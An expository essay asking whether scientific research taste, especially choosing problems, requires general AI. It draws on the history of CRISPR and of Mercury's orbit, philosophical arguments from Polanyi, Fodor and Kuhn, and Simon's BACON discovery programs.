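# Research taste and problem selection as a test of whether science needs general intelligence

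## What research taste is and what the test asks

Research taste is the judgment scientists use to make choices that no rule or calculation settles. It guides which problems they work on, which experiments they run, which odd results they pursue, and how they interpret their findings.

People have recently begun to argue about what sort of AI system could have research taste. On the generality view, taste needs general intelligence, so science done with narrow AI alone would lose much. A narrow system here means one built and trained for a single task or field, such as a protein-structure predictor. A general system has knowledge and skill across most subjects, as a frontier language model does. On the narrow-learning view, a system confined to one field, or to one kind of judgment, can learn taste. On the human-direction view, the machine may not need taste, because people can supply it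 and narrow tools can do the rest.

### A case from Alicante

In 1989 Francisco Mojica began a doctorate at the University of Alicante on how a microbe from a Spanish salt pond copes with changes in salinity. He started with the genes behind the gas-filled vesicles that keep the cells afloat. Another group published the main result first, so he moved to uncharacterized stretches of the genome where salt seemed to change the DNA chemically. A sequencing film from August 1992, one of the few readable ones the laboratory had produced, showed a segment 30 DNA letters long repeated at regular intervals. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera recall in *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria* that they first took the pattern for an artefact. More sequencing showed at least 14 nearly identical copies.

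Ten years of mostly failed explanations followed. Mojica put extra copies of the repeats into a related microbe, saw fewer cells survive, and wrongly inferred that the repeats help to share out DNA when a cell divides. Back in Alicante after a postdoctoral stay in Oxford, he applied for grants but got none, because reviewers did not think salt-loving microbes were a good model. He tried the idea in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and saw no clear effect, and he looked for proteins that bind to the repeats and found none. Meanwhile, complete genomes were becoming public, and his colleague César Díez-Villaseñor wrote a program that found similar repeats across a wide range of microbes.

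The group found the answer in the "spacers", the stretches of DNA between the repeats, which it routinely compared with public databases. In the early 2000s one spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. Three more matched the same virus or a plasmid, a piece of DNA that passes between bacteria. The group then checked the spacers of 61 more strains and found outside matches for about 2% of those spacers. Published studies already showed that the matching viruses and plasmids could not efficiently infect strains carrying the spacer, though they spread well among close relatives that lacked it. This meant that the repeats were the memory of an immune system. Four journals rejected the paper before a fifth accepted it in October 2004. Biologists now call the repeats CRISPR. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, who shared a BBVA Foundation award with Mojica, showed that the machinery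 around the repeats could serve as a universal tool for editing genomes.

Research taste has four parts, and all of them appear in this story. *Problem selection* means choosing which question to work on. Mojica dropped the vesicles and later returned to the repeats with no money for them. *Experimental taste* means choosing which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. Mojica first arrived at the wrong explanation, then abandoned it through work on *E. coli*. *Noticing anomalies* means picking out results that conflict with what current theory or practice leads a researcher to expect. Other groups had reported such repeats in 1987 and 1991, and microbiologists soon used one set to tell tuberculosis strains apart, but by Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera's account, only the work on salt-loving microbes investigated their function experimentally. *Judging significance*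 means deciding how much a result should change what people believe or work on. Mojica's group and the journals disagreed about the significance of the group's finding, and the journals had a reason, since the experimental proof came only in 2007, from researchers at a Danish company and their Canadian collaborators.

The two authors are describing their own success, and they credit much of it to luck and to the arrival of complete genomes. Researchers who spent ten years studying an equally odd pattern, only to find it was an artefact, would probably not have written a memoir about it.

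### Rival definitions

Older and newer accounts divide taste into roughly the same parts. W. I. B. Beveridge, in a mid-century account excerpted by The Marginalian (2012), thought taste important in choosing profitable subjects, recognizing promising clues and deciding what to do when facts are few. He compared it to a writer's feel that a sentence is right, which usually comes without grammatical analysis. The comparison fairly describes tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, adds the choice of what to read to the choice of problems and methods. People who study AI research also distinguish strategic taste, for choosing the problem, from tactical taste, for choosing how to attack it. A scientist gets feedback on tactical choices much sooner. An experiment may give a result in hours or days, but it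 can take years to learn whether a problem was a good choice, and in Alicante it took about ten.

A researcher can be good at one part of research taste and bad at another, so a single score for "taste" is not very informative. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolate experimental taste. In their eight AI-research tasks, the model under test only describes experiments and reads the reports, while a second model, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. They measure taste by the computing time it saves, so a researcher who reaches a human expert's score with half the expert's computing time has twice the expert's experimental taste. Because each task fixes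 the problem in advance, the score doesn't measure whether the problem was worth working on.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, go the other way and define taste by impact. If c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t, the paper's impact is the sum of what one should expect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

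By this definition, a model has good judgement if it usually picks the paper with the larger I from a pair matched by field and date. It is good at ideation if the ideas it proposes have a high expected I. These definitions make taste measurable on hundreds of thousands of papers. But citations are only a proxy for importance, and in practice we can count only a few years of them. CRISPR drew very little attention for more than a decade after the first reports, so those reports would have ranked low in a count that stopped in 2000.

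### Three senses of "general"

"General" can mean that a system has broad knowledge, that it can do a broad range of tasks, or that it is free to act without supervision. None of these implies the others. The judging model that Tong and colleagues trained began as a language model with broad knowledge, but its job is to predict which of two papers will get more citations. A chatbot that only answers questions has broad knowledge and a wide range of tasks but no freedom to act. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives the auction bidding bot as an example of a system with freedom but hardly any breadth.

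Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the lines a little differently. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, he describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. His "generality" covers breadth of both knowledge and tasks, and his "intelligence" means competence. His example of a highly competent narrow system is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

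Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even humans have general intelligence. They distinguish being able to do many tasks from being able to learn any task, and argue that humans can do neither outside the range evolution prepared them for. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, loses to software that is not hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

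They may well be right, but that does not settle much about taste. A microbiologist who can do only a tiny fraction of all computable tasks still knows about viruses, laboratory equipment, rival groups and what her colleagues will find interesting. The open question is whether taste needs this ordinary human breadth.

### The argument

The case for general AI in science comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

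1. The most valuable science depends on research taste.
2. Research taste draws on open-ended knowledge of the world and on tacit understanding.
3. A system with that knowledge and understanding is a general system.
4. People cannot supply the taste in the system's place without large losses.

Therefore science at its best needs general AI.

Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the process needs a general mind somewhere, and that mind could be a person's.

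Hassabis often argues for something like premise 1. In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he called picking the right question the hardest part of science and said that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving it. He allowed that machines might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but doubted that they could yet pose a question of that depth. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI model Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The proof shows that a machine can do superb work on a problem a person chose, but it does not address Hassabis's doubt about posing questions,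 because Bernhard Riemann posed this one in 1859.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) argues that research taste is valuable, not just difficult, because some research proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time and money. I think premise 1 is the least disputed of the four, at least if it means that someone has to exercise taste at some point.

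Holders of the narrow-learning view reject premise 2 or premise 3. Someone who rejects premise 2 thinks that taste is a more compact skill than it looks, and that a system could learn it from a long record of which choices succeeded. Someone who rejects premise 3 can grant that taste takes a great deal of knowledge, much of it tacit, but deny that the knowledge has to reach beyond one field. Tong and colleagues note that experienced researchers' expertise usually covers only a few specialties. But their models don't clearly support the view, because they began as general language models and kept whatever breadth they had. The same problem applies to a suggestion by Govindan Rangarajan, director of the Indian Institute of Science, in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). He would apprentice a custom-built language model to a single master scientist, since training on many people's feedback tends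 to average out their judgments.

The Alicante case fits either reading of premise 3. Mojica's group needed to know about viruses, plasmids and published infection studies. These topics are far from salt tolerance, but they are all part of microbiology.

People who hold the human-direction view can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Aguirre, for example, argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because "we have those!" Much then depends on the word "large" in premise 4, since hardly anyone thinks that human direction has no drawbacks.

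"General" in the conclusion also means whatever it means in premise 3. Premise 2 is about knowledge and understanding, so it supports a need for broad knowledge and perhaps for a broad range of tasks, but not for letting a system act unsupervised. The argument supports unsupervised action only if premise 4 relies on people being too slow to make or approve each choice.

### Two ways to use taste as a test

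If research taste requires general intelligence, then any system that has taste is general. But a system that appears to show taste may not be general, because nobody observes taste directly. People observe a benchmark score or a discovery, which a system might reach with little taste, for example through a huge search or a lucky guess. The meaning of "general" also tends to shift. Taste might require broad knowledge and still be poor evidence of everything else that people mean by AGI.

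Hassabis proposes a test of the second sort. At the Indian Institute of Science, he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. He suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it is less clear that it would show the consistency across ordinary tasks that Hassabis says an AGI must have.

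Chess gives some reason to be cautious about guessing which abilities require general intelligence. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 guess that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and liable to get bored and ask to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue proved the guess wrong when it beat the world champion in 1997, since it could do nothing but play chess. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and research has neither, so this precedent is a weak basis for predicting whether research taste needs general intelligence.

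By the same logic, a narrow system with real research taste would refute the view that taste requires general intelligence. A general system with poor taste would not, because generality could be necessary for taste without being sufficient. A general system with excellent taste would show that general intelligence can produce taste, but it would not rule out a narrower system doing the same.

### Why the answer matters

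Some proposals for governing AI would permit only narrow systems or tools. A prominent one, from Aguirre, would cap computing power and keep AI under human control. If the generality view is right, a rule that allows only narrow systems gives up much of the best science AI could do. If taste can be learned narrowly, the rule gives up far less. If people can supply the taste, the rule mostly delays the science, and Aguirre concedes that cures would come later. He would still allow general but passive "oracles", systems that know a great deal and take no action of their own, so the argument that science needs broad knowledge is weaker against his proposal than against a ban on all general systems.

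## The case that taste needs general intelligence

The best arguments for the generality view come from philosophers writing about human scientists, decades before machines could do research. Michael Polanyi argued that scientists choose problems using knowledge they cannot state. Jerry Fodor argued that any fact might turn out to matter to a scientific question. Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers see an anomaly only if training has taught them what to expect. Only Fodor's argument directly supports breadth, so the view depends more on his argument than on Polanyi's or Kuhn's.

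### Seeing a problem

Polanyi was a chemist before he became a philosopher, and he knew from practice how worrying the choice of problems could be. In *Problem Solving* (1957), an essay he later worked into his book *Personal Knowledge*, he pointed out that a hard problem may prove insoluble and waste everyone's effort, while an easy one may waste just as much because mediocre results hardly justify talented people's time. The researcher has to sense something hidden but within reach, weigh its difficulty against the team's ability, and guess whether the answer will be worth the effort. Scientists make such estimates all the time, and well enough for others to rely on them. Polanyi concluded that recognizing a solvable and worthwhile problem is itself a discovery.

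Polanyi thought this also answered a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can search for what they do not know. If they know what they are looking for, there is no problem, and if they don't, they cannot expect to find it. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that Rekveld quotes in *more Meno*, Polanyi treats the puzzle as proof that some knowledge is not explicit. People do find good problems and solve them, so they must know important things that they cannot put into words. On his account, seeing a problem means sensing how scattered facts fit together before one understands them. The problem is good if that sense is true, and original if nobody else shares it.

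Polanyi modeled this on perception. Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi explained that we rely on the features as clues while we attend to the whole face. If we focus on the clues themselves, we tend to lose the whole, as a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may freeze. He believed that scientific discovery differs from ordinary perception only in range and degree.

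*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) argues that the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. One simple solution is that people can know what conditions an answer must meet without knowing the answer, as someone doing a crossword knows the clue and the number of letters. This works well for problems that have already been stated, but less well for problem selection, because nobody has managed to write down the conditions that a good problem must meet.

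Polanyi probably has a point about choosing problems, but he does not show that the choice takes broad knowledge. One of his favorite examples of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which is a very narrow skill.

### Why the knowledge might have to be broad

Fodor, a philosopher of mind, gave an argument for breadth in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He divided the mind into modules and central systems. A module does one job, such as seeing or parsing speech, and can use only certain information. That is why you can measure two lines in an optical illusion, find them equal, and still see one as longer. The module that handles seeing cannot use the measurement. Central systems decide what to believe, and Fodor argued that the information they use cannot be restricted in this way. He drew his evidence from science, which he took to be the clearest example of people deciding what to believe.

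He wrote that scientific confirmation is *isotropic*, meaning that any established fact may bear on any hypothesis. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if somebody found the connection. He wrote that confirmation is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the whole body of belief. For example, scientists prefer a hypothesis that keeps their overall picture simple, and nobody can judge that by checking the hypothesis against one set of data.

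If confirmation is isotropic, a module that contains only one field may lack the deciding fact, and it cannot detect that anything is missing. If confirmation is Quinean, such a module cannot work out how accepting the hypothesis would affect beliefs outside the field.

Fodor's argument is about what to believe, but it extends easily to what to work on. To judge whether a question is worth asking, a researcher has to estimate how likely each possible answer is and how much difference it would make. If estimating the likelihoods takes open-ended knowledge, so does judging the question.

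### What makes an anomaly visible

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is about the expectations scientists bring to their results. It describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, most people identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. They became uneasy only at longer exposures, and a few never worked out what was wrong.

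Astronomers did much the same with Uranus. By Kuhn's count, they recorded it as a star at least 17 times between 1690 and 1781, and one good observer saw it on four successive nights without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, who had a better telescope, saw that it was too large for a star and announced that he had found a comet. Other astronomers took several months to conclude that it was a planet.

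Kuhn's argument gives the generality view only limited support. The background that makes an anomaly visible comes from long training in one field, and Kuhn thought this training was so useful because it was narrow. People who know precisely what to expect notice when it fails to happen. If he was right, a narrow system might be good at spotting anomalies, and breadth would be needed later, to decide what an anomaly means.

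### Uranus and Mercury

Two planets that strayed from their predicted paths show how hard that decision can be. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's motion based on Newton's theory of gravity. He could not fit the old sightings and the recent ones to a single orbit, so he dropped the old ones, but Uranus soon strayed from the new orbit too. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes out of place, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law failed at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used the errors to calculate where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

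In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Le Verrier found that it was moving 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. Le Verrier proposed the same explanation that had worked before, unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Within months a country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it on and off for about half a century, but it does not exist.

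The cure was a new theory of gravity. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from general relativity that the closest point of an orbit should advance, on each trip around the Sun, by an extra angle of

Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. For Uranus, the formula gives about 0.002 arcseconds a century, far too little for anyone at the time to measure.

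It is hard to say how astronomers could have told the two cases apart beforehand. The size of the error didn't help, since Uranus was further out of place but Mercury's error overturned the theory. The track record was misleading, because the discovery of Neptune was the best reason to believe in Vulcan.

Specialist knowledge helped a little. Relative to Newton's theory, Uranus had sped up until about 1822 and then slowed down, as it would if it were catching up with a large body and passing it. Mercury's drift was steady, which a ring of matter or a different law of gravity could explain about as well as a planet could. Le Verrier realized that a single planet of the right mass should be bright enough to see during an eclipse, so he preferred a swarm of small bodies. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account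 for Mercury's drift. Within a decade, better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. A well-read astronomer of 1910 therefore had good reasons to doubt both Vulcan and Hall's adjustment.

But nothing in astronomy pointed to the explanation for Mercury's orbit. Einstein built his theory from the behavior of light, the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, and a kind of geometry that his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn. He already hoped to explain the orbit in 1907, eight years before he had a theory that could. This is the sort of case Fodor had in mind, where the decisive facts came from several fields that seemed unrelated to the problem.

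In 1859, even someone who knew everything known at the time would probably have favored another planet as the explanation, and with good reason. James Clerk Maxwell had not yet published his equations of electromagnetism, and Bernhard Riemann's lecture on curved spaces was still unpublished. Broad knowledge made a difference only once the relevant physics and mathematics were available, so the example does not show that a broad mind would have chosen correctly from the start.

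Le Verrier's two planets also illustrate an objection to Polanyi. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum asked how Polanyi's account distinguishes a real discovery from a cherished but fruitless speculation. According to Jha, part of Polanyi's answer was that scientists start from knowledge their whole community shares, which limits their mistakes. But Le Verrier had as much of that knowledge as anyone alive, and he was as sure of the matter inside Mercury's orbit as he had been of Neptune. Polanyi admitted that scientists feel the same conviction about false discoveries as about true ones. He claimed only that their intuition has a chance of being right.

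### Is finding a problem just more search?

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, thought that choosing research problems called for no special powers. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argued that scientists look for problems in much the same way that chess players look for moves, using rules of thumb to search a space of possibilities. He thought that what people call insight is ordinary recognition.

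Simon offered his own career as evidence. As a student in 1935, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation money between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. His economics courses had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. Nobody in Milwaukee seemed to think that way, and he couldn't see how they could, since no one knew how to compare the returns. He spent the next 52 years studying how people decide when they cannot do what economic theory says. Without the economics, he wrote, he would have found the officials' behavior entirely natural. He and Deepak Kulkarni had also written a program, KEKADA, that simulated the biochemist Hans Krebs's research on urea. It flags a result that violates its expectations and then looks for an explanation, and Simon thought the same approach might have saved him a lot of work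 in 1935.

The story supports Simon's claim that problem finding is not mystical. It gives less support to the view that a narrow system could find problems, because Simon was surprised only after he applied ideas from economics to a study of city government.

The fullest case against Simon's programs is *Artificial intelligence for science*, by the Harvard researchers Battleday and Gershman (2024). It distinguishes an "easy problem" from a "hard problem". In the easy problem, people have already specified the inputs, the outputs and a measure of success, and the machine searches for the best solution, which may take superb engineering. The hard problem is to come up with the problem. The scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect, and often has to revise both as the work goes on.

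They examine STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that "discovered" the role of oxygen. Its authors gave it two beliefs from the early 1770s, when chemists thought that metals contained an inflammable substance called phlogiston. (Calx is what remains when a metal is slowly heated in air.)

mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + oxygen

Substituting the first belief into the second gives calx = calx + phlogiston + oxygen. Cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston plus oxygen equal to nothing, which is absurd. The program looks for the smallest repair and adds oxygen to the mercury side of the first belief, so that mercury and oxygen yield calx and phlogiston.

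Antoine Lavoisier had to resolve almost everything that made the discovery hard before the problem was fit for a program like STAHLp. Chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, so they would not have put a gas in the equation. They had many other observations, including evidence that metals other than lead did not gain weight on heating. They also did not treat reactions as equations that had to balance, and many believed that substances could dissipate into nothing. Lavoisier had to decide that air belonged to chemistry, weigh it along with everything else, and test theories by whether the weights balanced.

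Battleday and Gershman find the same pattern in AlphaFold2, the protein-structure predictor. The original problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds over time. AlphaFold2's designers replaced it with an easier one, predicting the final shape from the sequence, because they had many sequences and a type of neural network suited to them. Choosing that problem required taste, which came from the designers.

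These cases show that people did the hard part of several celebrated achievements, but not that the hard part takes general intelligence. Battleday and Gershman estimate that most graduate students need two to five years of training before they can generate good problems within their own field, which suggests that the skill depends on specialist knowledge. They also say that the constraints on a theory come partly from outside its field, which favors the view that taste needs general intelligence. Their 2024 conclusion that only humans can solve the hard problem was a judgment about the systems of that time.

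In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Alvin Djajadikerta raises a related worry about systems that learn by prediction. He describes a model that researchers trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits very accurately but relied on a patchwork of statistical regularities and formed no representation of gravity. Such a system could presumably learn Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds as one more regularity, without flagging it as an anomaly. But Djajadikerta is criticizing training for prediction, which is also how most general models learn. He argues that making AI bigger will not by itself produce new scientific frameworks, so his warning applies to general systems at least as much as to narrow ones.

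### What Hassabis and Amodei claim

The heads of two leading AI companies have made versions of the argument. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis repeated his view that posing questions is harder than answering them, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He suspected that AI still lacked one or two ingredients needed to pose them, but did not think it was impossible.

In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Hassabis lists three things that make a problem suitable for existing methods: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective. This is close to Battleday and Gershman's description of the easy problem. His team also looks for questions whose answers would open new branches of research, but none of the three conditions identifies those. He expected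 human experts to supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so, which in practice puts him near the human-direction view for now.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects AI to do a biologist's whole job rather than mainly analyze data. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

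His reasons are partly about taste. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. He notes that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. For part of that time the Alicante group was waiting for genome databases to grow, and better taste would not have made them grow faster. Amodei himself lists missing data among the things intelligence cannot make up for. Repeated success might also reflect a good laboratory and a famous name, not just skill.

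Amodei's virtual biologist also only partly fits the generality view. It does everything a biologist does, but a biologist's knowledge is mostly about biology. Amodei separately defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, but he never argues that the biology requires the other fields. A researcher who worked on a 2023 project testing language models on scientific tasks came closer to making that argument. The researcher came to think that the abilities needed for autonomous science resemble general problem-solving more than expected, and so might appear first in a powerful general model. The same researcher still thought science was unusual in one way, because a new finding can discredit much of what a model learned in training.

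### Ideal science and working science

The most obvious reply to Fodor is that he describes an ideal. Any fact may in principle bear on any hypothesis, but working scientists ignore nearly all facts. They read a few journals, trust the methods of their field, and stop when they have a good enough answer, which Simon called satisficing. He thought people have to do this because their time and computing power are limited. If human scientists succeed while ignoring almost everything, a machine might too.

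A system confined to one field can also use a much wider range of information than one of Fodor's modules. A chemistry system could weigh any chemical fact against any other and judge how a new hypothesis would affect the whole of chemistry. Fodor's argument applies to it only when a judgment depends on something outside chemistry.

It is also possible that isotropy is a property of the scientific community rather than of any one scientist. The Mercury problem took 56 years to solve and involved astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, most of whom knew little of one another's work. Einstein needed Grossmann's help with the geometry. A collection of narrow systems, each expert in one field, might together cover the same range of knowledge.

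Defenders of the generality view can reasonably reply that scientists ignore most facts but can stop ignoring one when it becomes relevant. While Maxwell was modeling electromagnetism as a mass of spinning vortices, he saw that neighboring vortices would rub against each other. He remembered that engineers put idle wheels between gears to solve the same problem, so he added similar particles to his model and found that they could represent electric current. Charles Darwin took the idea of competition for scarce resources from Thomas Malthus's economics, which nobody would have listed in advance as something a naturalist needed to know.

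The success of human specialists also doesn't show that specialist minds are enough, because even a narrowly trained specialist has the general knowledge of an educated adult, and it is hard to tell how much of it she uses. Studies of how well scientists' judgment holds up outside their fields bear on this question more directly than Fodor's philosophy does.

The answer to the point about communities is less convincing. Somebody has to notice that a result in one field matters in another, and defenders can say that this takes a mind that understands both. But understanding two fields requires much less than understanding most of them, and Grossmann did not need to know unrelated fields such as botany.

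The argument's strength therefore depends on how often distant facts are decisive and how much of science's value comes from those cases. Maxwell and Darwin are memorable partly because they are exceptional. If such cases are rare but account for much of the most important work, narrow science could be productive and still miss a great deal. Fodor offers no way to estimate either quantity, and a few famous examples are not enough to do so.

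Fodor thought that nobody understood how any mechanism could weigh a whole body of belief at once, and he doubted that cognitive science would make much progress on the problem. Taken in full, his argument is as much a problem for general AI as for narrow AI. His pessimism is harder to sustain now that language models routinely apply material from one field to questions in another. This does not show that they weigh everything they have learned, as Fodor's ideal demands, but people do not do that either.

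### Tacit does not mean unlearnable

Polanyi thought that a strictly formal procedure could not make a discovery, but his own examples show how someone can acquire knowledge that nobody can state. Medical students struggle for weeks to see anything in an X-ray of a lung, and then they see it. Their teachers cannot put the skill into words, so the students learn it from examples, and afterward they cannot put it into words either. Such examples count against the view, which some people take Polanyi to have proved, that machines cannot have taste because nobody can write down the rules.

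Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, though they could not identify them. Polanyi takes this as direct evidence that people can learn something without knowing what they have learned.

Machine learning works in a broadly similar way. Programmers write rules for learning from examples, and the resulting skill is stored in millions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. Hassabis argues that intuition is just knowledge that the brain has picked up from experience and cannot consciously inspect, "not magic". Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible. Polanyi believed that nobody can solve a hard problem without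 a reliable sense of getting closer to the solution, and AlphaGo's learned estimate of which side is winning serves much the same purpose.

AlphaGo is strong evidence against the claim that tacit knowledge is beyond machines. It also weakens the link between tacit knowledge and general intelligence, because it could only play Go.

Defenders reply that Go and X-rays are unusually easy to learn from. Every game of Go has a winner, and a program can play millions of games. A later test or operation often shows whether a student read an X-ray correctly. Good problems in science are much rarer, and it can take decades to find out whether a problem was a good one. As Battleday and Gershman remark, there was only one Lavoisier. Experiments also do not always show which theory is better. Djajadikerta notes that Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory at first explained the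 known data about equally well. There is no agreed formula for judging ideas when such evidence is missing. Simplicity and a good analogy are both promising signs, but J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom had both and was wrong.

Defenders can also argue for breadth from the shortage of examples. If one field has too few great choices of problem to learn from, a learner could pool examples from many fields, and would then have to understand those fields. But pooling helps only if good problems in different fields, such as chemistry and linguistics, have enough in common that examples from one improve a learner's judgment in the other.

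## The case that taste can be learned narrowly

Herbert Simon thought that scientists look for problems much as chess players look for moves. He compared finding a problem to finding gold while picking wildflowers. A scientist working on an old problem can come across a new one if something odd catches their attention. If finding problems requires nothing more, a fairly simple program might be able to do it, and Simon and others set out to write such programs.

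### Kepler's third law by computer

Pat Langley began the BACON programs in the late 1970s and developed them with Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. The programs search tables of measurements for laws. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) explains how the fourth version finds Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit it.

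The program starts with the distance D and period P of six planets, with D measured relative to the Earth's distance and P in days. It relies mainly on two rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product.

| Planet | D | P | 1,000 × D/P | 1,000 × D²/P | 1,000,000 × D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
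| Venus | 0.722 | 224.2 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.6 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.5 | 1.20 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.3 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides one by the other to get D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

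A few more rules of the same kind led BACON to Ohm's law and to several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry. For Ohm's law, the program received only the names of some batteries and wires and the current that each pair produced. It gave each wire and each battery a number, chosen to fit the measured currents. Physicists call the wire's number conductance and the battery's number voltage.

People had made some important choices beforehand. They gave BACON the planets' distances and periods, and left out their colors and brightness. They measured distance from the Sun, which makes sense only to someone who accepts Copernicus's picture of the solar system. For Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water, they supplied the sines of the angles instead of the angles. Simon compared the need for suitable data to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins "first catch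 the rabbit". BACON also can't design experiments or recover from an overly broad generalization.

People can find a law in numbers, as BACON does, without knowing any astronomy. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon reports that four of fourteen college students found Kepler's law when they saw the numbers without labels. Kepler had looked for such a relation since the 1590s and found it only in 1618. The students' success supports Simon's view that discovery needs no special powers. It also suggests that much of the difficulty lay in arriving at those two columns of numbers.

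BACON doesn't fit either side's case well. It used the same rules for planets and batteries, so it did not learn the taste of any one field, but it also had no broad knowledge of the world. Simon and colleagues argued that this is normal at the frontier of science. Experts have powerful methods for familiar problems, but nobody has them for a new subject, so a revolutionary scientist has to search by trial and error, much as a beginner does. If they were right, extensive knowledge helps less with the most original work than the generality view implies.

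Simon's own experience shows what may come after the BACON stage. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Simon noticed that these fractions fit the formula 1/[i(i + 1)], where i is the number of times a word occurs. He then found a mechanism that would produce them, in which a word is more likely to come next the more often the writer has already used it. Picturing a chain of pools, each filling from the pool above and draining into the one below, helped him find it. He admitted that his theory of discovery did not explain where that picture came from.

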